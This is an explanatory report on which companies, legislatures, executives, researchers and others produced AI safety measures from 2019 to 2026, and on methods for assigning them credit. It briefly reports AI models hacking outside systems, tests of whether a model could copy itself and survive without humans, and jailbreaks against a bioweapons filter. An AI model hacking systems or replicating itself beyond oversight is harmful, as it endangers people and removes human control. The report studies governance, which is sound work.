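# Which actors produced AI safety measures from 2019 to 2026

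## What counts as an AI safeguard, and who could have produced one

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm by changing how people build, test, release or use an artificial intelligence system. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, a law that requires a company to report accidents, and an app store rule against apps that make fake nudes. In 2019 such measures were mostly one-off decisions by companies. By 2026 several governments had written them into law, and companies, legislators, presidents, regulators, courts, campaigners and researchers could all claim some part in that.

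A measure counts as a safeguard if somebody does something differently because of it. Principles usually don't qualify. In May 2019, for example, the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, agreed that AI should be robust, secure and safe, but no engineer could tell from that what to change. Research agendas and announcements don't count either, because they list questions or report intentions. They may lead to safeguards later, but counting them would give any actor credit just for publishing.

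The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is a recent hard case. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump described the one-page pact as "morally binding" and that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. The accord is a promise about safeguards until a signatory builds one of those layers.

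### Four levels of strength

Some safeguards are much easier to ignore than others. They fall into four levels, from easiest to hardest to ignore: published statements, internal procedures, working controls and enforceable duties. Biological weapons are a good running example because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented its steps against them in some detail.

A published statement identifies a harm and who is worried about it. For example, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard lab kits have removed some of the old material obstacles, and that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can guide a struggling amateur in a way a web page cannot. A statement barely qualifies as a safeguard because it doesn't stop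 anyone from causing the harm. It belongs on the scale mainly because some actors never did more than publish one.

An internal procedure changes what a developer's staff must do. Anthropic ran trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its protections removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and the group with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. Writing a plan is much easier than producing a virus, though, and an earlier laboratory trial with only eight people had found no benefit from Claude. The procedure has force because the company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, contains an if-then commitment: if a model could significantly help people with basic science training to make such weapons, the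 company must apply stronger protections.

A working control acts on the system itself. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one that the company switched on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Separate language models check what users type and what Claude writes in real time, and block a narrow class of content. Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly fine, then trained the filter models on artificial examples of each. The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get around a model's defenses, rather than single facts such as the formula for sarin.

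The filter runs by default, but vetted users can get exemptions. It sometimes blocks legitimate questions, and outside testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, which Anthropic then took steps to fix. Anthropic also kept the right to turn the filter off if it decided the model did not need it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, says that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

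SB 53 requires a company to keep a promise it wrote itself, but does not require it to filter anything. The company may change the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

The levels rank strength, not the order in which safeguards appeared or how much harm they prevent. Anthropic's filter, for example, came four months before its published explanation. A good filter that no one required may well protect more people than a legal duty to follow a vague document.

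### Terms from law and testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators need something they can measure, so they use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. SB 53 covers models above 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning in the total. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the same figure and also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations.

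The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that put three models above the American threshold and around fifteen between the two. Those three came from xAI and OpenAI, yet Kodama and Chen list Google and Anthropic among the developers that SB 53 governs. The lists probably differ because developers rarely publish their compute, so outsiders have to guess. Compute is also only a proxy for danger, since a small specialized model could do serious harm while staying under every threshold.

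Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what a model produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filter. Red-teaming means attacking a system as a malicious user would, to find its flaws before someone else does. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its intended uses, limits and test results. A system card usually also covers the filters and other software around the model. SB 53 requires a report of this kind with each new frontier model, and a system card meets that requirement.

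An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The theft of model weights is reportable within five days in Europe, but in California only if it leads to death or injury.

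In a third-party audit, someone other than the developer tests the model or checks whether the company followed its own rules. Developers have fought hard against this safeguard. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, according to CSIS, so the law only requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Illinois legislators kept the requirement in their own bill, SB 315.

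### Who can do what

Developers hold the weights, so they can change a model directly and quickly. They can also produce statements, procedures and controls without anyone's permission. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve included protections on deployed models, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. A developer cannot bind itself in a way that an outsider can enforce unless it signs a contract or a legislature passes a law.

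Legislatures can create duties that outlast the lawmakers who voted for them, but they act slowly, and the companies they regulate get a say in the drafting. Executives, meaning presidents, governors and their departments, can act within days, but a successor can undo their work just as fast. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models before wider release. Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars interpreting the order as mandatory licensing.

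Regulators investigate and punish violations of laws that others wrote, sometimes long before chatbots existed. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT in 2023. Safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. By mid-2026 the US center had testing agreements with five developers, but it depends on their cooperation and cannot block a release. Courts can order a company to change a product or pay damages, but only after someone sues. The prospect of damages may also influence companies that have not been sued.

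Campaigners and journalists have no direct control over a model, but they can make inaction embarrassing. Basu recounts that on the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Universities, think tanks and evaluation nonprofits supply ideas, test methods and trained people. METR, one of these nonprofits, introduced the idea of the frontier safety framework in 2023, and companies began publishing their own frameworks that September.

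Cloud firms rent out the computers, app stores control distribution, and large buyers provide revenue. Each can refuse to do business with a developer or write a safety condition into a contract without waiting for a law. The Biden order tried to use the cloud firms' position by directing officials to draft rules requiring American cloud firms to report foreign customers who trained large models.

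The same people are also active in several of these places. CSIS gives the example of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who backed California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. This overlap makes it hard to say which actor produced a given safeguard, and dividing the credit requires a separate method.

### Chronology, 2019 to 2026

The events below concern civilian AI, since military and intelligence systems come under separate rules. Public evidence is richest for the United States, Britain and the EU, partly because of who publishes in English and who took part in making the rules. CSIS notes that the Global South was conspicuously absent when these rules took shape. Each measure's level is the one it had reached on the date given, and a dash marks a veto, a lawsuit or a move against existing safeguards.

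| Date | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| February–November 2019 | OpenAI holds back its full text generator GPT-2, then releases it in stages | Working control |
| May 2019 | OECD countries adopt AI principles | Published statement |
| June 2020 | Amazon suspends police use of its facial recognition software for a year | Working control |
| May 2022 | Clearview AI settles a lawsuit and agrees to stop selling its face database to most private US companies | Enforceable duty |
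| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | Enforceable duty |
| January 2023 | The US standards agency NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework | Published statement |
| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority acts against ChatGPT, which goes offline there for about a month | Enforceable duty |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | Published statement |
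| August 2023 | China's rules for public generative AI services take effect | Enforceable duty |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework | Internal procedure |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Enforceable duty |
| November 2023 | Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain | Published statement |
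| November 2023 | Britain launches its AI Safety Institute to test models | Internal procedure |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | Published statement |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | Enforceable duty |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | – |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide | – |
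| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | – |
| May 2025 | The US Take It Down Act makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, deepfakes included | Enforceable duty |
| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on its bioweapons filter | Working control |
| June 2025 | Experts convened by Newsom publish the California Report on Frontier AI Policy | Published statement |
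| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start to apply | Enforceable duty |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Enforceable duty |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Enforceable duty |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws | – |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Enforceable duty |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect | Enforceable duty |
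| April 2026 | Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws | Working control |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review before release | Internal procedure |
| June 12, 2026 | A US export control directive bars non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Enforceable duty |
| August 2026 | Scheduled start of EU enforcement against general-purpose model developers | Enforceable duty |
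| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Published statement |
| November 2026 | California publishes recommendations for mandatory standards and outside testing | Published statement |

A law can be enacted well before it is put into practice. SB 53 came into force three months after it was signed, while the EU scheduled enforcement against frontier developers to begin more than two years after it enacted the AI Act.

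Political judgments in this field also become outdated quickly. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and CSIS concluded in its analysis to June 2026 that this idea had lost traction. Five months later, California Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, proposed in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state itself have the power to order an emergency shutdown. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

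## How to decide who deserves credit for a safeguard

In 1966 the US Congress passed a car safety law sponsored by Senator Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Commerce Committee. Much of its wording came from a bill that had not passed, written by Abraham Ribicoff, a junior member of the committee. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* uses the case to argue that a law's official sponsor is a poor guide to who produced it. It finds that about half of the bills that become law in the US do so as part of another legislator's bill.

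Credit for AI safeguards is even harder to assign because many of the candidates are outside the legislature. A company may have built the safeguard before any law required it, using an idea that a think tank had already published.

### Five roles

Identifying who did what is easier than deciding who "produced" a safeguard. The originator first sets out the idea. The trigger is the event or pressure that forces a decision, the adopter makes that decision, and the implementer builds the result. The enforcer can punish a breach. In the car safety case, Ribicoff was an originator and Magnuson led the adoption.

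Different actors tend to fill these roles because anyone with expertise and time can come up with an idea, but few have both access to a model and the power to punish its developer.

For example, METR originated the kind of safety framework that called for Anthropic's bioweapons filter. Anthropic decided to adopt the filter because of worrying results from its own tests, and it also implemented the filter. No outsider could enforce the framework until SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

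The actors behind a safeguard may also be opponents. For example, families who sued chatbot companies helped trigger parental controls, which those companies implemented. Some roles go unfilled, as when nobody implements or enforces a published statement.

### Tracing the decision through documents

Process tracing is the standard way to investigate a single decision. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of evidence chosen to help distinguish between hypotheses. An investigator lists the competing explanations, puts the drafts, emails, votes and public statements in date order, and works out what they would expect to find in that record if each explanation were true. The investigator first needs an accurate description of each stage, because nobody can explain a change between two drafts without knowing what both contained.

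Collier sorts evidence into four tests by how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. The examples here test an imaginary claim that a lawsuit made a company add age checks to its chatbot.

| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company's lawyers were hiring at the time | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
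| Hoop | The company knew about the lawsuit before it decided | Still possible | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | An internal memo gives the lawsuit as the reason | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Full minutes show which reasons the company discussed | Confirmed, and rival explanations eliminated | Eliminated |

These categories aren't entirely rigid. A memo could be smoking-gun evidence or a cover story, depending on who wrote it and for whom. In a 2019 addendum, Collier noted that rival explanations can both be true, and that newer Bayesian methods let researchers use evidence to adjust their confidence by degrees. Both points matter for AI companies, which can worry about both a harm and being sued for it.

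*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) applies process tracing to the AI rules of SymPy, a free software project for algebra. One contributor started a discussion of poor AI-written submissions in October 2025, and another drafted a policy in January 2026. The policy, which the project adopted weeks later, covered people using AI but not agents acting alone. On February 12, weeks after the policy was adopted, an autonomous AI agent submitted code to the project, and a third contributor proposed a rule change the next day. The incident therefore deserves credit for triggering a revision, but not for the original rules, which came from months of earlier discussion.

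In an undergraduate thesis, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) examines why the EU weakened its planned rules for general-purpose models in 2023. Large multinationals such as Google and Microsoft lobbied hard in the first half of the year, but the text got stricter. It weakened after European start-ups, including France's Mistral AI, joined the lobbying and the French, German and Italian governments shifted position. Wang credits the start-ups with the change. The sequence suggests that the multinationals' lobbying was not enough by itself, but it doesn't separate the start-ups' influence from that of governments that may have wanted national AI champions anyway.

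Public documents also leave things out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina, used interviews as well as 49 governance documents, because the documents did not show what constraints officials had worked under. Formal records can also make an outsider look more influential than they were. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,664 public comments to US agencies on AI, cites earlier research on 854 federal rules. In that research, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject because it helps them defend the rule in court.

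### Looking for borrowed wording

Shared wording can reveal an unacknowledged source. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) compared the 2010 US health care law with the other bills before the same Congress. They split the bills into 119,704 distinct sections, which made 7.2 billion possible pairs, and used a quick filter to cut these to about 1.6 million. They then used an algorithm borrowed from genetics to find matching runs of ten words and extend each match outward, adding points for agreement and subtracting them for differences, until there were too many differences.

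They also had to separate real policy from boilerplate, such as the standard clauses that authorize spending or require a report. One match was a rule giving mothers break time at work to express milk, which had first appeared in a Senate bill that never left committee. Other provisions came from bills by Republicans, none of whom voted for the final law.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) applies a similar technique to AI policy by counting identical phrases of five, eight and ten words in official guidance for schools. It includes an example of wording that Utah and West Virginia share with a template from the nonprofit TeachAI. The counts can't establish who copied whom. Dates help, but two documents may also have copied from a third.

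Copying can be detected only if the copied document is available. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* matched state laws to nearly 1,000 proposals from a business lobbying group, which was possible only because someone had leaked them. Copying is also harder to detect when the borrower rewrites the text. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) addresses this by training models on 4,721 pairs of passages that people had labeled by how closely they were related. Even when the text matches perfectly, officials in different states may carry it out differently, as Linder, Desmarais and colleagues point out in *Text as Policy* (2018), which compared about 500,000 state bills.

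Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of policies from one government to another. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied smoking rules in the 675 largest US cities and found evidence of four mechanisms: cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with their neighbors, imitated bigger cities, and complied with pressure from state governments. Who deserves credit depends partly on the mechanism. A city that others learn from has a good claim to be an originator, while a state that forces its cities to act is closer to a trigger.

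Similar policies don't prove that any of this happened. Gilardi (2016) treats diffusion as a process and warns against equating it with convergence, since governments facing the same problem may reach the same answer independently. The EU AI Act is a good test because many people expected a "Brussels effect", in which the EU's rules become the global standard because its market is so large. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, an open-ended process in which governments try out rules and revise them.

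### Comparing companies before and after

Suppose a new law requires large AI developers to publish their test results. Before legislators introduce the bill, two out of ten large developers publish them, and so do two out of ten small developers outside the law's scope. A year after the law takes effect, the numbers are eight and five. It would be a mistake to credit the law with all six of the new large publishers, because the practice was spreading anyway. The usual estimate is:

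effect = (change among exposed companies) − (change among unexposed companies)

Here the difference is 6 − 3, or three companies. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

Comparing AI developers that a law covers with those it doesn't is an unreliable way to measure the law's effect. The covered developers are usually the biggest, with the most money for safety work and the most to lose from a scandal. Small developers may also copy the big ones, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. And there are very few companies to compare. Shipan and Volden studied 675 cities over 25 years, whereas METR found only twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and most of them faced the same summits, lawsuits and bills at about the same time.

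### Removing an actor from the story

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines an actor's counterfactual contribution as the value of the world with that actor minus its value without that actor. This measure works well when one actor is involved but badly when there are several.

A hypothetical law needs a legislature to pass it and a template to work from. Either a company's published policy or a nonprofit's draft could serve as the template, and both exist when the law passes. The legislature's counterfactual contribution is the whole law, because there would be no law without it. Removing either template alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Each template therefore gets zero credit by this measure, even though the law would have been impossible without at least one of them.

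The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, handles this better. It averages what an actor adds over every order in which the actors could have arrived:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of n actors, S is any group that leaves out actor i, and v(S) is what that group could achieve alone. The term in brackets is what actor i adds by joining the group. The fraction is the share of possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the example, v(S) is 1 if the group can produce the law and 0 if it can't.

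| Order of arrival | Who makes the law possible |
|---|---|
| Legislature, company, nonprofit | Company |
| Legislature, nonprofit, company | Nonprofit |
| Company, legislature, nonprofit | Legislature |
| Nonprofit, legislature, company | Legislature |
| Company, nonprofit, legislature | Legislature |
| Nonprofit, company, legislature | Legislature |

The legislature gets 2/3 of the credit, and each template gets 1/6. The shares add up to one law, interchangeable actors get equal shares, and an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. Sempere considers these properties a strong reason to prefer Shapley values to simple counterfactuals, but admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

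The example assumes that the two templates are perfect substitutes and that neither depended on the other. If the company could not have written its policy without the nonprofit's draft, the company gets no credit, and the legislature and the nonprofit get half each. That may be closer to how safety frameworks developed, since METR's idea came first. The example also assumes that nobody else could have supplied a template and that every order of arrival counts equally.

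A more serious problem is that the answer depends on how one counts the actors. Counting the legislature as two chambers that must both agree raises the lawmakers' combined share from 2/3 to 5/6 and halves each template's share to 1/12, even though the law is the same. The calculation is useful for showing that a replaceable contributor can still deserve credit, but exact percentages for real actors would be false precision. SB 53, for instance, drew on both company practice and outside proposals, and nobody knows whether it would have passed with only one of them.

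### Where credit goes wrong

Whoever announces a safeguard tends to get the credit. The bill that became the 2010 health care law began as a few pages on mortgage help for military personnel, sponsored by Congressman Charles Rangel. The Senate replaced the contents with 906 pages on health care, so a count of laws by sponsor would credit Rangel with a reform he hadn't proposed in that bill. Presidents and summit hosts get similarly misplaced credit when they announce safeguards that companies have already built.

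A promise may also describe what a company was already doing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on their 2023 promises but could not tell whether signing had changed the companies' behavior, so a high score doesn't show that a promise had any effect.

Prevented harms are difficult to count because they leave no victims or headlines. Collier discusses a similar problem in Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since the Second World War. Tannenwald argued that horror at the first bombings created a taboo. She had to show that people felt this horror, and how widely, before she could use the taboo to explain why later presidents held back.

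Investigators can measure how often a bioweapons filter blocks dangerous requests and how long skilled testers need to get past it. They can't tell how many of the people it blocked would have gone on to build a weapon. A year without an attack is weak evidence that the filter prevented one, since there might have been no attack without it. It would also be wrong to deny the filter credit because no attack took place.

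Some safeguards are secret. A company that explains exactly how it protects its model weights may help a thief, and a government may classify its test results. Public evidence therefore favors companies that publish a lot over companies that do the work without publicizing it. Secrecy also gives companies an excuse. Outsiders can't check a claim like "we do this but can't discuss it", so the safest entry for such a measure is "unknown".

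### When companies act before the law does

Credit is hardest to assign when a company acts because it expects a law. It may comply years early to avoid a rushed change later or to persuade legislators that the law is unnecessary. The safeguard then looks voluntary, and the law looks useless because little changes when it takes effect.

This can even reverse the result of a before-and-after comparison. If four of the ten large developers in the earlier example started publishing test results while the bill was pending, six would already be publishing on the day the law took effect. If eight are publishing a year later, an analyst who starts counting on that day sees an increase of two. If the small developers went from two to five over the same year, the estimate is 2 − 3 = −1, and the law appears to have reduced the number of companies publishing by one. Counting from before the bill was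 introduced gives the earlier estimate of plus three.

A bill can lead companies to adopt safeguards even if it never becomes law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but companies had to take the bill seriously for months before that. The threat of a law can also prevent a stronger safeguard, if a company responds by adopting a weak policy early and legislators drop a stronger requirement because of it.

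Timing alone rarely settles who deserves credit for a safeguard. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework two years before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so it could hardly have been complying early with that law. But EU legislators had been debating duties for general-purpose models since 2022, and companies could see that some kind of regulation was likely. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic was acting in anticipation of regulation.

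Better evidence would be an internal plan that mentions the bill, or a company policy that reuses wording from a draft. It would also help to know what happened when a bill failed. A company that promptly drops its new policy was probably responding to the threat of regulation, although one that keeps it may simply expect another bill. Companies' explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company fighting regulation has an incentive to say it acted voluntarily, while legislators have an incentive to say their bill caused the change.

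### The coding rule

From here on, each safeguard gets four entries.

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Role | Who was originator, trigger, adopter, implementer and enforcer, with a blank where nobody filled the role |
| Strength level | The highest level reached: published statement, internal procedure, working control or enforceable duty |
| Type of harm | Catastrophic risk, present harm or both |
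| Status in December 2026 | In force, adopted but not yet in effect, rolled back, or unknown |

Catastrophic risks are mass-casualty misuse, major cyberattacks and loss of control of an AI system. Present harms are those already happening to individuals, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss, sexual deepfakes and self-harm linked to chatbots. A rollback means repealing, weakening, postponing or failing to enforce a safeguard after its adoption. If a law or order contains several safeguards, each gets its own entries.

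An announcement alone is not enough to credit an actor with a role. An originator must have described the specific idea before the adopter's decision. A trigger, including a pending law, needs some evidence besides timing, such as a stated reason, a court order or testimony from someone involved. If the evidence is suggestive but incomplete, the role is "probable". No actor gets a percentage of the credit.

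Under this rule, President Biden is the adopter of the duty to report safety tests in Executive Order 14110, AI developers are the implementers, and the federal government is the enforcer. The duty was enforceable and aimed mainly at catastrophic risk, and its status is "rolled back". New York's RAISE Act is also an enforceable duty, but its status is "adopted but not yet in effect" because it doesn't start until January 2027.

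## How universities, think tanks and evaluation nonprofits supplied the ideas

Researchers outside AI companies and legislatures can still originate safety measures. Their best-documented success is the if-then commitment, which a small nonprofit was proposing to companies in early 2023. By September 2025, a version of it was in California law.

### Who came up with responsible scaling policies

Frontier safety frameworks were first called "responsible scaling policies". Scaling means making models more capable, mostly by training them with more compute. Painter (2025) says in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that METR formulated the idea in early 2023 with input from Paul Christiano and other advisers. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Painter runs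 METR's policy team and so has an interest in this account, but other people's documents support it.

Publication dates alone would misidentify who originated the idea of responsible scaling. State Senator Scott Wiener was the first to publish, in mid-September 2023, with SB 294, a placeholder bill that would have made AI companies "practice responsible scaling", according to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on September 19, and ARC Evals did not explain the idea on its own website until September 26.

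Wiener's announcement names Christiano's center as a consultant on the bill. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its policy. That is better evidence than METR's own account, because companies rarely credit others for something they published first. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanks Painter and Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language.

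ARC Evals originated the idea, and Anthropic wrote the first full version with its help. ARC Evals wanted each developer to say which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, how tests would detect those abilities early, and what protections they required. It also asked whether the developer would pause if the protections weren't ready, and how outsiders could check. Anthropic responded with a scale of "AI Safety Levels", loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy, Anthropic (2023), says that Christiano and ARC Evals advised on its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. It also lists government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States as influences.

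### From a web page to the law

ARC Evals said in September 2023 that it had been consulting with "several parties", and pointed to Wiener, Anthropic and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary. This probably explains why the same unusual phrase appeared in a state senate, a company and a British ministry within weeks, since all three could have picked it up from the same advisers.

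Donelan asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and they did so on October 27 (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). The same day, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices, starting with "responsible capability scaling", under which companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to protections at each one and prepare to pause if the protections weren't in place. The government said the thresholds should be specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had met them, but that it was not mandating any of the practices.

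OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says both followed "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight months. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Painter says METR directly helps many companies write theirs, so some of the similarity between the frameworks comes from sharing an adviser.

METR later compared company policies with the new laws. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The unreached tier preserves the original idea of if-then commitments quite well, since their purpose is to plan for models that don't exist yet.

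Legislators mostly left out the "then" half of if-then commitments, the protections a developer must adopt. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) observes that requiring developers to have some policy of this kind is a large part of the most promising regulation, but that no law comes close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. He thinks this is because it is much easier to require what developers already do. In 2023, ARC Evals had hoped that voluntary policies would be a testbed for stricter rules, but insisted that they were no substitute for regulation. It strengthened its statement on regulation that October after readers complained. Christiano also argued that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023).

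### "Trust but verify"

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a group of experts he had convened wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. It released a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June.

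The report's central idea was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but harm may occur while they wait for proof. They can avoid both problems by requiring companies to produce evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and publish their reasoning, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

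Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, after the report came out. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from his office, says the bill "enacts recommendations" of the governor's experts. Under the coding rule, a stated reason like this is enough to make the experts an originator. But Wiener also had a political reason to credit them, because he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the last bill.

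Not all of the law came from the experts, however. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* begins the law's history with SB 1047, but the duty to disclose safety plans goes back further, to SB 294. CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, also goes back to SB 294, and Wiener's office traced it in 2023 to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. The experts' main contribution was probably to make a milder version of an existing idea acceptable to Newsom.

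Less of the "verify" half has become law than of the "trust" half. SB 294 proposed a body to review companies' disclosures and carry out audits, but the final version of SB 53 did not even require outside evaluation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list stronger outside assessment, and giving the government enough information about serious incidents, among the things California needs to work on.

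### Private regulators

An older proposal would have given verification to specialists. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that governments were too slow and knew too little to write detailed rules for AI. Their alternative works in stages:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
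2. It licenses private companies to act as regulators.
3. Each AI developer must choose one of these regulators and pay for its services.
4. The government checks whether the regulators are achieving the outcome, and can take away their licenses.

Competition should push the regulators to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, but it could also push them to be lenient, since developers choose who regulates them. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The scheme therefore depends on a government that can judge the regulators, even if it can't judge the models itself.

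SB 813, which California Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. The idea probably came from Hadfield and Clark, who had described licensed private oversight more than five years earlier. They wanted to make this oversight compulsory, but SB 813 made it optional. The bill did not become law in 2025.

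### Where compute thresholds came from

The compute thresholds in these laws also seem to have started with researchers. A team at OpenAI laid the groundwork in 2018 by calculating that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible legal threshold. Two months later, Wiener's office announced SB 294, which used computing power as its trigger. The announcement repeated OpenAI's doubling figure but gave no number for the threshold. President Biden's executive order adopted 10^26 in October.

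The order gives no source for its number, so Anderljung and colleagues are only the probable source. The later steps are clearer. KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills* reports that Wiener said SB 1047 drew heavily on the Biden order, and SB 53 kept the same figure. So an example in a research paper probably became a legal boundary in about two years, although nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations rather than somewhat above or below it.

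### Research that became practice

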